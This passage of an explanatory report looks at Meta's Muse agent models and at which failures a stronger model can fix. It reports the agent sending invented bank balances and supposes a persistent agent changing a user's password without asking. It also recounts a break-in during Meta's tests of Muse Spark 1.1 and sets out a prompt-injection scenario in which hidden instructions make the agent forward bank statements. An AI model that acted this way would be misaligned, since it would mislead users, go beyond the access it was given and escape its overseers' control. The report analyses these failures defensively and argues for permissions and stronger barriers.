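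This would be valuable in an agent that practised on copies of websites, because users will send it to thousands of sites that Meta never copied. But Meta chose both sets of tasks, and two models are too few to show that size made the difference. A fairer test would use websites chosen by someone else after Meta had finished training.

### Muse Glimmer

Muse Glimmer, released on 10 August, is a much smaller model that anyone can download. It has 30 billion weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and scores 6 on the current index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer*. It is better at using tools than that score suggests. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in August that it scored 24% on the banking test, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 18%.

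When Fried asked about open models, Wang mentioned Glimmer and technology that lets people put their Muse agent onto hardware. He would not say whether Meta would also release Wonder's weights. Glimmer could appeal to someone who wants an agent at home and will accept more mistakes, but running the model at home would not by itself make the agent safe.

### What a stronger model can fix

A stronger model helps most with long errands, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and never corrects its mistakes, it will complete a 30-step errand without error about 40% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 74%. Real agents can correct some mistakes, so the true figures should be higher.

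Better models may also make things up less often. On a test of general knowledge, Muse Spark's hallucination rate fell from 73% in April to 38% in July and 28% in August. The rate fell because the model left more questions unanswered; its share of correct answers also fell, from 45% to 38%. An agent should likewise send nothing when it has no news about its user's bank account.

Yet in November, after these improvements, employees received what Meta called invented bank balances. A model can decline to answer a quiz question, but a built-in prompt to engage the user encourages it to come up with something to say. Meta could train the model not to do this, or it could change the software so that the model runs only when a new email or a real bank alert arrives. The second solution is simpler and doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

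Permissions have a similar advantage. Suppose an attacker sends a hidden instruction to 100,000 Muse users, asking the agent to forward their bank statements, and the model obeys one time in a thousand. The attacker gets a hundred people's statements. With a model ten times more resistant, the attacker still gets ten people's. If none of the users has allowed Muse to email strangers, and all of them refuse when it asks, the attacker gets no statements with either model.

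A stronger model can't make up for overly broad permissions. With the same access to notifications, a more capable model would read private Signal messages just as easily and might draw more conclusions from them. In the keyboard sale, a better model might have realized that Matt Robb wanted to approve the buyer before giving out his address. A rule that withholds home addresses until the user agrees would have protected him without the model having to guess what he wanted.

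Some improvements could make failures worse. Meta promotes a feature of Wonder called Active Focus, which keeps the model working toward a goal and trying other approaches when it meets an obstacle. This could fix the failure in which the agent stopped watching for tickets after 15 minutes. But a more persistent agent may also more often get past a login page by changing the password without asking. Meta says Wonder checks with the user before important actions, so the risk depends largely on whether the model classifies a password change as important.

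The break-in during Meta's tests of Muse Spark 1.1 also began with a setup mistake, which gave the model internet access. Meta blamed the test environment, which an outside partner had built. A model that was bad at hacking would probably have done no damage with the same access. As Meta's models improve, such mistakes will do more damage, and the barriers around the agent will have to get stronger.
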